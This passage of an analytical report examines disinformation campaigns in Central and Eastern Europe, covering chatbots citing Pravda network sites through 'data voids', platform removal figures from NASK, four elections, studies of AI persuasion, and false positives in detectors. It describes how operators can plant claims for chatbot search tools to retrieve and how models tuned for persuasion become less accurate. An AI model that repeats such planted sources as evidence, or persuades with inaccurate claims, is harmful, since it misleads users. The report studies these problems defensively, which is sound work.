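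The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 of the 320 answers to the narrow prompts, or about 11%, and in none of the 96 answers about well-known claims. The researchers attribute this to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so the search finds only poor ones. If the network had influenced the chatbots more deeply, its sites should also have appeared in answers about well-known claims.

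Four of the 34 answers used the Pravda links to support a false claim. Most of the others warned the reader in some way, but about a third of them presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

Information gaps and manipulation, which the study's title contrasts, can occur together. Someone who invents a story about a secret laboratory also creates an information gap, because no reliable source has had a reason to write about a laboratory that doesn't exist. The researchers acknowledge that gaps can be artificial. Their evidence counts against the idea that the network has corrupted chatbots in general, but it is compatible with an operator planting specific claims for search tools to find.

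The Demos audit fits this explanation. Its 50 narratives came from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group under EU sanctions, founded by the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. One narrative was that Ukraine processes dead soldiers into meat products. Few reliable sources would have discussed this claim. All five models cited the foundation favourably at least once.

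OpenAI replied that it has since retired the model Demos tested, and that it had offered that model only to developers, not in ChatGPT. This is reassuring for ChatGPT users, but less so for a ministry, which would probably build its own assistant on a model for developers. Mistral made a similar distinction between its raw models and its finished product.

There is less evidence from the region itself. Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025) tested chatbots on questions about the Baltic states. Claude listed two Pravda articles among its sources, and Grok listed one Pravda article and two from Sputnik. This shows that chatbots can retrieve such sites when asked about Baltic subjects, but not how often they do.

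### A ministry's assistant that searches the web

Ordinary users rarely ask about claims that exist only on Pravda sites, but a ministry's analyst does so every day because checking new and obscure claims is part of the job. The low overall rates in the peer-reviewed study are therefore less relevant to a ministry than the 11% for narrow questions. Copilot produced almost all the citations behind that 11%, so it cited the network in roughly two out of five of its answers to narrow questions. Microsoft may have improved Copilot since April 2025, but a ministry should check before relying on it.

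The ministry can block known Pravda domains and sites under EU sanctions, which deals with the simplest cases. A block list cannot stop a story that has moved to a site without an obvious Russian connection. The fake Malaysian news site that Anthropic found, for example, republished Russian and Chinese state media without naming them. Non-Russian operators also target chatbots. In *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (2026), Orr Bueno describes how a marketing firm working for the Israeli government created a fake American institute, which published more than 100 reports in little more than a week.

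Blocking these sites completely would also prevent analysts from studying the propaganda. A better design would let the assistant read the sites but require it to label them as material under investigation and never use them as evidence for a factual answer. The assistant should also count copies of an article as one source, using the copy-detection methods described earlier, and tell the analyst when it finds no reliable source.

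Switching off web search would close the retrieval route, but the assistant would then depend on what its model had learned. A model made for the ministry's own country is not necessarily safer. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) compared four open models built on the same base but further trained for different language communities. They asked about ten disputed wartime narratives in Ukrainian, Russian and English. The model adapted for Ukrainian resisted Russian disinformation least when the questions were in Russian, and the one adapted for Russian rejected it most strongly. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, but the result is a good reason for a Ukrainian ministry to test its assistant in Russian too.

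Such a test should repeat each question, because the answers vary. In the peer-reviewed study, Gemini's answers differed on whether to support a false claim in 17% of comparisons between repeated answers, against 3 to 4% for the other chatbots. The ministry would also have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model or the search tool. It cannot yet rely on regulators to do this. EU DisinfoLab reports that the research group AI Forensics found a gap between two EU laws that leaves ChatGPT's search function without proper risk oversight.

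Governments can also fill the voids by publishing more reliable information on neglected subjects, as both Nimmo and the peer-reviewed study recommend. A ministry could put a short refutation of a marginal story on its website, in each relevant language, without promoting it. A chatbot asked about the story would then have something reliable to find. Few people would come across the page by chance, so publishing it should not conflict much with the advice to leave marginal stories alone so as not to give them more readers.

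## Does detection reduce the harm?

Detection leads platforms to remove some fake accounts and posts, especially those that impersonate real people. It is less clear whether this reduces the number of people a campaign reaches, and no one has yet reliably measured its effect on any election in Central and Eastern Europe. Experiments show that answering false claims can change beliefs, but most took place under conditions unlike those of a real campaign.

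### Found, removed, reached, persuaded

Officials often mix up four measures: the number of items they found, the number that platforms removed, the estimated number of people the material reached, and the number of people who changed their beliefs or votes. The last matters most and is the hardest to obtain.

A campaign can use many fake accounts and still reach few voters. In April 2025 NASK uncovered more than 15,000 fake accounts, mainly on X, that were spreading false warnings of terrorist attacks during Poland's presidential election. *Parasol Wyborczy*, the government's report on protecting the election, credits NASK with neutralising them. But the campaign was aimed mainly at English speakers, and NASK did not see its content spread into Polish, so few Polish voters are likely to have noticed the accounts or their disappearance.

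Figures for reach can be just as misleading. Science in Poland's *Abortion, vaccines and health education top list of Polish health disinformation targets* gives NASK's estimate that false narratives about health education drew 7.45 billion views in 2025, from nearly 34,200 mentions. That is almost 218,000 views per mention and about 200 for every person in Poland, so the total cannot be a count of people.

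Sampling what users see gives a better idea of exposure. *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (Vincent and Crisan, 2026) compared six platforms in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia. PPC Land's *TikTok leads platforms in misinformation exposure* reports that in the project's first round, about 20% of TikTok posts on subjects such as health, migration and the war in Ukraine, weighted by how many people saw them, contained false or misleading information.

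The second round, in October 2025, also compared accounts with similar numbers of followers. Science Feedback (2026), which led the project, found that accounts on X that repeatedly posted false or misleading information got about ten times as much engagement per post as credible ones, up from about four times in the first round. On YouTube the ratio rose from about 8.5 to 11. These figures cover all misinformation, much of it about health, not just foreign campaigns. But they suggest that exposure depends heavily on which accounts attract attention, so removing thousands of accounts that nobody reads may hardly reduce it.

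### What the platforms did with NASK's reports

NASK publishes unusually detailed figures on removal. In the table, the 2025 figures come from *Reakcja platform społecznościowych na zgłoszenia w 2025 roku* (Kaczmarczyk, Popadiak and colleagues, 2026), and the figures for the first half of 2026 come from Rzeczpospolita's *Platformy społecznościowe ignorują dezinformację. Polska szykuje milionowe kary* (2026).

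| | All of 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Items reported | 46,511 | Over 65,000 |
| Removed | 5,572 (12%) | 4,400 (7%) |
| Moderated in another way | 31,638 (68%) | 11,300 (17%) |
| Rejected or unanswered | 9,301 (20%) | About 49,500 (76%) |

"Moderated" covers measures ranging from a warning label or users' note to cutting part of a video or suspending an account. Kaczmarczyk and colleagues count a report as rejected if the platform refuses it or does not answer within two weeks. NASK describes the 76% as reports to which platforms "failed to respond", but by the 2025 definitions this group would include refusals.

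Even the responsible minister has confused removals with all platform responses. In October 2026 Krzysztof Gawkowski said that platforms had reacted to only 12% of reports in 2025, according to Money.pl's *Wicepremier nie gryzie się w język. Ujawnił, co robią internetowi giganci* (2026). In NASK's report, 12% is the share removed, and platforms moderated another 68%. The share removed or moderated therefore fell from 80% in 2025 to 24% in early 2026, but comparing the 24% with Gawkowski's 12% would make it seem to have doubled.

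Most of that fall probably comes from X, which received 73% of the reports in 2025 and moderated 91% of them, mainly by suspending bots. *NASK prześwietlił social media. Raport pokazuje, że jest gorzej niż myślicie* (Bliźniuk, 2026) reports that X rejected 79% and removed 2.5% in the first half of 2026. These percentages could mean that X became less willing to act or that NASK sent it a different mix of material.

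The 2025 figures are quite different without X. The other platforms removed 39% of the items and rejected or ignored 54%. TikTok removed 70%, Facebook 40% and Google's services about 9%, while Telegram removed none of the 12 items it received.

Removal also depends on the type of material. In the first half of 2026, nearly 77% of the reported impersonations of public figures and institutions came down, but more than 85% of the reports about false information failed. Democracy Reporting International, which monitors elections, found and reported 735 TikTok accounts posing as parties or candidates in five elections in 2024 and 2025, and TikTok removed a similar share, 78.9%.

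A moderator can check an impersonation against the real person's account. Judging a misleading claim, such as one about the exhumation of Polish war victims in Ukraine, requires knowledge of the local context, and the claim may break no rule. This is a problem for defenders who use language models, because the models are best at finding claims and narratives, and platforms often leave misleading ones up even when the detection is correct.

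In the second quarter of 2025, X rejected 94% of the reports that NASK passed on from the public and institutions, but only 4% of those from NASK's own monitoring. Part of this gap comes from what was reported rather than who reported it, because NASK's own reports were mostly about bot networks, which are easier to recognise from their behaviour.

The election figures should be read with the same care. Platforms left up 76% of the 3,812 election-related items that NASK reported that quarter. But 2,656 of NASK's reports concerned possible breaches of election silence, and platforms rejected 2,296 of them. Election silence is the Polish ban on campaigning on polling day and the day before. If NASK counted all the rejected reports as election-related, they make up about four-fifths of what stayed up. According to gov.pl, typical cases were photographs of marked ballot papers and hashtags hinting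 at a candidate. These may be illegal, but most probably came from ordinary voters, not foreign operators.

Debunk.org has published a report on its work as a trusted flagger in 2025. The DSA requires such reports to list the number of notices by platform and type of illegal content, and what the platforms did about them, so outsiders can see how often a flagger's notices succeed. Like NASK's figures, however, the report covers only items found and removed, and a fraudulent advertisement counts the same however many people saw it.

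Most of these counts don't show how quickly platforms act. Platforms do not tell NASK how long they take to consider a report, so its analysts have to check each item themselves. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, estimated that a typical tweet gets half its views in about 80 minutes. If X removes a post after two weeks, NASK can record a success even though almost everyone who was going to see the post has already seen it. Removing an account is more useful because it also prevents later posts, at least until the operator opens another account.

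### Why a rising count is not a success

NASK sent more reports in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. There may have been more campaigns, or NASK may have looked harder or found a few very large bot networks, so the increase doesn't show whether the defence is working.

The share of reported items that platforms removed fell from 12% to 7%, but the number removed rose from about 460 a month to about 730. The same figures can therefore support a minister's criticism of the platforms or an agency's claim to be getting results.

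The best-known Polish figures have the same problem. Gawkowski said that the authorities identified 24,000 disinformation incidents before the 2025 election and had 16,000 accounts removed, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Counter-Disinformation Center to help secure 2027 elections* (2026). The two numbers overlap, since 16,000 of the roughly 23,700 reports that NASK considered justified between January and 2 June were about the fake accounts, according to Gov.pl. Only 3,836 of the reports that NASK passed on were related to the election.

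"Removed" is also too strong for most of the accounts. NASK counted 2,623 items of all kinds that platforms removed in the first half of 2025 and 16,397 that they moderated, so most of the 16,000 accounts must be in the second group, which includes suspensions. The practical difference may be small, since a suspended account cannot post, but a platform can restore the account.

More than 15,000 of the accounts belonged to the English-language operation described above. Its operators put QR codes and puzzles in their posts, which the Polish government (gov.pl) interprets as an attempt to distract analysts from other campaigns. If so, the hours NASK spent on these accounts served the operators' purpose. A language model could sort such material and save analysts time, but an agency that measures itself by the number of accounts it reports has little reason to ignore these accounts.

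### Four elections

Romania's authorities acted only after the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024, which Călin Georgescu, a little-known candidate critical of NATO, unexpectedly won. Ten days later the president published intelligence documents describing about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in Georgescu's favour in the two weeks before the vote. On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the election. The documents were evidence of coordination and hidden funding, but nobody established how many votes the accounts had changed. Who was behind the accounts is also disputed. The investigative site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, a mainstream rival, had paid for one of the TikTok campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu.

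The pro-European Nicușor Dan won the repeat election in May 2025, but the authorities had barred Georgescu from running, so the result does not show what would have happened without the TikTok campaign. The late response also fed disinformation in Poland, where one of the most frequent false narratives in that spring's campaign was that the government planned a "Romanian variant", in which it would annul the vote and arrest inconvenient candidates.

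Poland's defenders started work months before the vote. NASK monitored more than 3,000 websites and accounts and had a direct channel to eight candidates' committees. By the end of April it had found 176 cases of accounts impersonating candidates, and platforms had blocked 169 of them. It also helped remove more than 400 accounts of the Social Design Agency, the company behind Doppelganger, though few of their posts were about the candidates.

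In Poland, 135 political advertisements on Meta's platforms promoted one candidate and attacked two others. The accounts behind them spent more in one week than any official campaign committee. NASK found links to people and companies outside the EU, although Meta said that the administrators were in Poland. NASK alerted the security services and Meta in the second week of May, shortly before the first round on 18 May. The advertisements stopped after NASK also published a warning. This is some of the best evidence that exposing a campaign reduced its reach, but it is not conclusive, because the advertisements had been running since April and, according to gov.pl, may simply have expired.

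On gov.pl, the Polish government describes the whole programme as effective, citing the calm voting and a turnout of 71.63%, the highest in a presidential election since 1990. Neither is good evidence, because an influence campaign can succeed without disturbing the voting, and a close contest also brings out voters.

In Moldova, the reporters, researchers and companies described earlier did most of the detection that became public. The BBC published its undercover investigation of the paid posting network a week before the parliamentary election of September 2025. The state took stronger measures than reporting content to platforms. Police detained 74 people over an alleged Russian-backed plot to cause riots, and the electoral commission excluded two pro-Russian parties in the last days of the campaign. The governing pro-European party won with about 50% of the vote. The network failed to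 bring that party's opponents to power, but the result does not show whether this was because of exposure, arrests, exclusions or voters' existing opinions.

Hungary's media regulator, NMHH, published a report on its work as national coordinator for the DSA for the April 2026 election. The report covers what the regulator did, which is a poor guide to what voters saw. Klara Vlahčević Lisinski of the New Lines Institute, an American think tank, argues that the election proved the value of independent media, fact-checking, media literacy and persuasive democratic campaigning, and that these matter more than regulation. This is plausible, but nobody can tell from one election which of the four worked. Foreign campaigns are also hard to find in Hungary because Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, openly used AI-generated videos against its opponents.

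Detection came early in Poland and Moldova and late in Romania, but the timing cannot be shown to explain the different outcomes. The four countries had different attackers, voting systems and candidates, and there is no way to know how the same elections would have gone without a defence. The winner's views on Russia are not a measure of success either, since voters are free to elect a critic of the EU or NATO. No public evidence shows that a language model was decisive for detection in any of the four countries.

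### How far do such campaigns persuade?

Research on older campaigns found little effect. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) combined a survey of about 1,500 Americans with data on what appeared in their Twitter feeds before the 2016 presidential election. They found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to accounts of Russia's Internet Research Agency, and that these users were mostly strong Republicans. They found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. The study covered one platform and could have missed small effects, but it is a good reason not to treat view counts as evidence of changed votes.

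Language models could change this in two ways. The first is to make ordinary propaganda cheaper to produce. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a Russian-linked fake news site before and after it began using a language model. Afterwards, the site published more articles on more subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them as persuasive as before, but no more so.

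The second way is through conversation, which has larger effects. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to chat with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. One experiment took place during Poland's 2025 presidential election. In Poland and Canada, the model moved supporters of the opposing candidate by about 10 percentage points, far more than political advertisements usually do. The effect was smaller in the United States. The models persuaded people mainly by offering factual claims and evidence, some of which were wrong.

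In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, which would be unlikely to deter a hostile operator.

The participants in these experiments had agreed to talk to a model and gave it their attention for several minutes. Doppelganger's operators cannot count on either when they paste a comment under a stranger's post, so the results are a better guide to what a biased chatbot could do to users who trust it than to the effect of a bot network.

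Surveys measure fear of disinformation better than they measure its effects. In a poll of 1,000 Poles in May, 72% believed that online disinformation was fuelling tension between groups, and 47% considered it as serious a threat as a conventional military attack, Polskie Radio reports. Respondents may be right, but they cannot observe what their own views would have been without the disinformation. A NASK study described in Rzeczpospolita's *Kto jest bardziej podatny na dezinformację?* (2026) comes closer to measuring effects because it looked at how people respond to particular items. True but negative news more often caused fear, while disinformation caused anger and disgust, and young people were more susceptible. These reactions do not necessarily mean that disinformation changed how people voted.

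### Do answers work?

If platforms leave most false claims up, defenders have to answer them. The best-known experiment using a language model to do this is by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. Participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to their specific reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Most participants still believed the theory to some extent, but few other methods have had such a lasting effect.

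People may have been persuaded because they trust a machine more than a human opponent. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this by telling some of their 955 participants that they were talking to a human expert. The conversations worked about equally well whether participants thought they were talking to a human or a machine, which suggests that the arguments mattered more than who seemed to be making them. A ministry might therefore get similar results by having its staff present the model's evidence, though staff could not hold as many conversations.

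Conversations with a language model can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory about which participants were unsure. A version without safeguards increased belief as effectively as it reduced it, and the standard version performed similarly. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less persuasive when it argued for the conspiracy, and a later corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief. Requiring models to stick to the truth therefore favours defenders, but attackers will not impose that rule on their own models.

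Short verdicts from a model are riskier than conversations. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which Americans judged political headlines with or without a fact-check by ChatGPT. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, yet its fact-checks did not make people better on average at telling true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks by humans did. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when its verdict was uncertain.

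That version of ChatGPT is now very old, and current models make fewer such mistakes. The lesson about uncertainty still applies, because a model may have no evidence about a new rumour of troop movements. "I can't confirm this" is an honest answer, but some readers may take it as a sign that the rumour could be true. In *@Grok is this true?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand found more than a million requests for fact-checks to Grok and another chatbot on X in 2025. The chatbots' models agreed with professional fact-checkers somewhat less often than the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

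Defenders can also warn people before a false claim reaches them, which researchers call prebunking. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) showed YouTube users short videos about manipulation techniques such as scapegoating. Within a day, viewers were about 5% better at recognising the techniques. Google later ran a similar campaign in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia about false claims against Ukrainian refugees. The videos helped most in Poland and had almost no effect in Slovakia, perhaps because Google had dubbed them into Slovak instead of making them for a Slovak audience. This suggests that although a language model can translate a warning in seconds, translation may not be enough.

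Later experiments tested warnings about elections. Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025) told Americans and Brazilians in advance how officials keep elections secure, which increased their confidence in the results and reduced belief in fraud. The information worked at least as well without an explicit warning that others might try to mislead them. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) used a language model to write such messages about American election rumours, and the effect lasted at least a week. This approach could suit smaller countries, since a ministry could prepare accurate explanations of postal voting or vote counting months ahead, before anyone knows which rumour will spread.

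These studies measured what people believed, but rarely what they did. Most were also in English and paid people to read the correction. A Moldovan who follows only pro-Russian Telegram channels may never see a correction, and might not trust one from the government.

### What a proper test would need

A proper test would follow each step from the software to the voter. Two teams could monitor the same stream of posts, one with a language model and one without. The organisers would compare how long each team took to find a campaign, how many campaigns it missed and how many false alarms it raised. This would measure what the model adds, which none of the figures above does.

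The next step is to find out whether acting on a detection reduces exposure. Platforms would have to supply the number of people, excluding bots, who saw an item before and after the response, and the study would need a comparison group. Defenders can hardly ignore a dangerous campaign to run an experiment, but they are often unsure whether to answer a marginal story at all. They could choose at random which of those stories to answer, then see whether answering stopped the stories or gave them more readers.

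Warnings are easier to test. A government could first show them in randomly chosen districts, and survey people in those districts and in others before the warnings and several weeks after. The survey should ask about true claims as well as false ones, because a warning that makes people distrust everything does harm. Researchers should publish their plan in advance and their results whatever they are. They should also be independent of the agency or supplier whose work they are judging.

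Effects on votes may be too small to detect even then. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference *d* between two groups, when about half of each supports a candidate, researchers need roughly this many people in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / d²

Detecting a difference of one percentage point (*d* = 0.01) requires about 39,000 people per group, while an ordinary opinion poll has about 1,000. Yet Karol Nawrocki won Poland's 2025 election with 50.89% of the vote, so a shift of less than one point would have changed the winner. A campaign, or a successful defence against one, could therefore decide a close election without a normal survey detecting its effect.

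Poland could run some of these tests before its parliamentary election in 2027. A new government centre for combating disinformation, which opened in September 2026, will coordinate the protection of that vote. Its head, Paweł Olszewski, has said that success would mean a new way of thinking and cooperation across parties, according to 24Kurier.pl's sponsored article *Rządowe Centrum Walki z Dezinformacją zapowiada ofensywne działania, a nie tylko analizy*. The centre could achieve both of these reasonable political aims without reducing the number of people who see or believe a false story.

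## What happens to lawful speech when a detector is wrong?

A detector can seem accurate and still flag far more genuine posts than campaign posts, because campaign posts are rare in an ordinary feed. Someone whose genuine post is flagged may never notice if an analyst discards the alert. At worst, they face a public accusation or lose their account. Human reviewers catch many of these mistakes but also make their own.

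### Why most alerts may be false

Suppose a team collects a million posts, of which 1,000 belong to a hostile campaign. The base rate, the share of all items that really belong to the category sought, is then 0.1%. The team's detector catches 90% of the campaign posts and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

Correct alerts: 1,000 × 0.90 = 900

False alerts: 999,000 × 0.02 = 19,980

Precision: 900 / (900 + 19,980) ≈ 4.3%

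An analyst would have to read about 22 genuine posts for every campaign post. For any base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*:

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When campaign posts are rare, precision depends mainly on how *f* compares with *b*. For half of the alerts to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.09% of genuine posts. The table shows the effect of a lower false-positive rate or a second check.

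| Detector | Campaign posts flagged | Other posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flags 2% of other posts | 900 | 19,980 | 4.3% |
| Wrongly flags 0.1% of other posts | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 2%, then an independent second check | 810 | 400 | 67% |
| 2%, then a second check that repeats half the mistakes | 810 | 9,990 | 7.5% |

The second check examines only the flagged posts. It confirms 90% of those from the campaign, so it misses another 90 campaign posts. If its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, it wrongly confirms only 2% of the genuine posts that were flagged. If the two tend to make the same mistakes and it wrongly confirms half of those genuine posts, precision barely improves.

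The narrative filter built by Schneider and colleagues had a precision of 66% in a collection where about 12% of posts appeared to be manipulative. At the same error rates, its precision would fall to about 1.4% in a feed where one post in 1,000 was manipulative.

That estimate is probably too pessimistic. The collection consisted mostly of political posts, while an ordinary feed is full of recipes and football results that a filter would rarely mistake for propaganda. A team can raise the base rate by collecting only political posts, but those are also the hardest to judge.

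Large platforms report much higher precision, though mainly for other kinds of material. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, but these figures include nudity, which is easier to recognise than a foreign campaign. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) instead gives errors as a share of everything posted, at under 0.1% of the "hundreds of billions" of items in a quarter. That could still mean more than 100 million wrong removals. Error rates can also change suddenly, as they did late in 2025, when a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

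### Why a second model may not help

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A ministry that buys the two best models from rival suppliers may therefore get less protection against errors than it expects.

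Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overrated models weaker than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. A second model that reviews a detector's alerts could likewise accept false alerts when it makes the same mistakes as the detector.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting, where the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. Whatever the cause, both models will probably flag a sincere post that reads like propaganda. None of these studies tested detectors of information operations, so the share of repeated mistakes in the table is only an illustration.

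When language models share errors, several organisations can also misjudge the same person. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. Similarly, if one platform's model wrongly flags a writer's style as suspicious, the models on several other platforms may do the same.

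### Whom have defenders wrongly accused?

A detector is most likely to wrongly flag people whose ordinary posts resemble hostile ones. Satirists imitate propaganda, and journalists quote it. Opponents of a war or a government policy may reach the same conclusion as the Kremlin for their own reasons. Russian speakers write in the attackers' language and may share some of the views that a campaign exploits.

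Many accounts that spread false claims are not bots. *Too Little, Too Late* (2025) examined 428 Twitter users who had posted misinformation about Russia's war against Ukraine. The researchers checked by hand the accounts that a bot-detection program had flagged, and considered only 12 of the 428 possible bots. The others could include both paid and sincere posters.

Several documented false accusations date from 2018, before defenders had today's language models. Early that year EUvsDisinfo, the EU's database of Russian disinformation, listed articles from the Dutch newspaper De Gelderlander and the websites GeenStijl and The Post Online. *Dutch Parliament Approves Motion Calling To Disband EUvsDisinfo* (Schenk, 2018) reports that the outlets had quoted pro-Kremlin sources or criticised Ukraine. The outlets complained and turned to lawyers, and the Dutch parliament voted to call for the project's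 closure. *EUvsDisinfo Publicly Retracts Disinformation Labels After Lawsuit Threats And Political Pressure* (Schenk, 2018) reports that EUvsDisinfo removed the articles and admitted on 8 March that it had "wrongly included" them. A wrong entry in such a database can also cause errors in software. Hul's team, for example, used posts from EUvsDisinfo to test language models.

British newspapers called two Twitter accounts, Ian56789 and Partisangirl, Russian bots after a government briefing named them. Both owners then appeared on video. Channel 4's *How Twitter users were wrongly labelled as Russian bots* reports that government sources confirmed the accounts were not bots. The sources insisted they had only called the accounts suspicious and part of a wider disinformation campaign. The owners had posted conspiracy theories, but the suggestion that the Kremlin directly controlled them appears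 to have been false.

Human experts had made a similar mistake. VOA's *Doing the Kremlin's Work* had reported their view that "Ian56" was a persona invented by a Russian. Then a man who said he owned the account appeared on British television. Ben Nimmo, now at OpenAI, had suspected that the account belonged to a troll factory. VOA quoted him afterwards as saying that it did not, although he still considered the man a troll.

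A third case shows that evidence about accounts can also mislead. In April 2018 Reddit published a list of 944 accounts it suspected of links to Russia's Internet Research Agency. Global Voices' *In the fight against pro-Kremlin bots, tech companies are suspending regular users* (2018) found that the list included three accounts of a digital artist in Omsk who posted about growing roses and a video game. The artist's use of several accounts and a VPN, which hides a user's location, may have triggered the ban. Reddit also banned Robby Delaware, an American living in Georgia, who had warned Twitter in 2014 about one of the agency's campaigns. Delaware's few posts in Russian were satirical or politically neutral.

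Reddit restored both users within about a week. In May, however, Twitter restricted nearly every account whose username matched one on Reddit's original list, including the artist's and Delaware's. Twitter had apparently copied the list with little checking, so Reddit's corrections did not help the two users there. Some accounts that did look fake escaped the restrictions. Global Voices warned that pro-Kremlin media could use such mistakes to dismiss the investigations as baseless.

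### What do the error figures cover?

Platforms publish some error rates by language. For the first half of 2025, Meta's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025) gives the share of automatic removals on Facebook that the company later reversed. It also gives the number of people who review posts in each language on Facebook and Instagram.

| Language | Automatic removals later reversed | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
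| Czech | 16.6% | 87 |
| Hungarian | 14.3% | 56 |
| Latvian | 10.2% | 3 |
| Slovak | 9.8% | 69 |
| Polish | 9.7% | 135 |
| Lithuanian | 8.0% | 11 |
| Bulgarian | 6.9% | 60 |
| Estonian | 6.4% | 3 |
| Romanian | 6.0% | 84 |
| For comparison: German | 18.5% | 635 |

These figures do not show that Facebook treats Romanian posts better than German ones. Romanians may be less likely to complain, or reviewers may be less willing to restore their posts. Meta says that not every restored post was wrongly removed, and that it does not restore every post removed in error.

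The table has no row for Russian or Ukrainian. The DSA requires the largest platforms to report accuracy for each official language of the member states, and neither is one. Platforms comply poorly even with this requirement. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. Only four gave accuracy by language, and X covered just seven languages. TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat gave figures by country instead, which would combine Latvia's Russian speakers with everyone else there.

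The Riga centre's tests included Russian, but its F1 scores do not show how often a model wrongly labels a Russian speaker as hostile. Neither its study nor Meta's report breaks down errors by dialect or political leaning.

A detector may wrongly flag one party's supporters more often than others if its categories overlap with that party's message. Schneider and colleagues found 41 groups, several of which present the AfD, a German opposition party, as the country's only saviour. Some AfD voters may sincerely believe this. The researchers give a single error rate for all posts, so it is unclear whether their filter misjudges AfD supporters more often than others. An agency could test its own detector by collecting posts from known genuine supporters of each party and comparing the share it flags.

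### From a wasted hour to a police file

A false alert that leads to no further action takes up only an analyst's time. Reviewing the 20,880 alerts in the first example at one minute each would take 348 hours, or nearly nine working weeks. At the lower false-positive rate, it would take about 32 hours.

Public labels do more damage because other people repeat them. The Dutch outlets obtained a retraction, but they had lawyers and political support, and an individual might have neither.

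Platforms can also show a post to fewer people without removing it. In the first half of 2025, Facebook did this to about 9 million items in the EU under its category for fact-checked misinformation, 78% of them automatically. Users complained about 207,579 of these decisions, and Facebook reversed 9,303, or about 4%, compared with 35% of complaints about removal that led it to restore posts. The lower rate may mean that the misinformation labels were mostly right, or that reviewers rarely reconsider a fact-checker's verdict.

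People who lose an account also lose access to their contacts and earlier posts. Facebook closed 108.7 million accounts in the EU in those six months, 97% of them automatically. It received 3.8 million appeals and restored 861,537 accounts. Most of the accounts it did not restore were presumably fake, but people who appealed successfully still had no access to Facebook while they waited. These figures include accounts closed for fraud and other violations as well as for foreign campaigns.

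The number of restored accounts should not be mistaken for the number of errors. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper by researchers at Meta, argue that successful appeals give only a minimum, because some people with a good case never appeal. If *R* is the number of reversals and ε the share of them that did not correct a real mistake, then:

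wrongful decisions ≥ (1 − ε)*R*

Suppose a platform removes a million posts, aims for an error rate of at most 3%, and reverses 47,000 removals. The target allows 30,000 errors, so the platform has missed it unless more than 36% of the reversals were unjustified. This test works only if the reversals concern the same million removals. Meta's account figures do not quite meet this condition, because some of the appeals concern earlier closures.

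According to the European Commission, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions under the DSA, and platforms have reversed 30% of them. The share of all decisions that are wrong could be lower, since people with a good case may be more likely to appeal.

A wrong entry in a police or intelligence file could do the most harm. An analyst might write that a post "resembles a hostile narrative", and another office might record this as "linked to a Russian campaign". The person who wrote the post may never learn of the entry and so could not appeal. Any count of successful appeals would then leave out the error.

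False accusations may also discourage people who were never flagged from speaking. A Russian speaker in Latvia who hears about a wrongful ban might stop writing about the war. Moderation statistics cannot measure this self-censorship because they cover only posts that people wrote. Researchers could survey people about whether they avoid certain subjects. They could also compare users who were barely penalised with users who narrowly escaped a penalty, to see whether the penalised users later wrote less about politics.

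### What does caution cost?

A stricter threshold protects genuine users but usually lets more campaign posts through. According to Trujillo and colleagues, Facebook reported a precision of 0.96 for its automated moderation in the second half of 2025 but a recall of only 0.52, which means the system missed almost half of the material it was meant to detect.

A detector is less likely to miss a whole campaign than a single post. If it had an independent 50% chance of catching each post, it would miss all ten posts in a campaign only about once in a thousand times. But campaign posts often copy one another, so a detector that misses one may miss them all.

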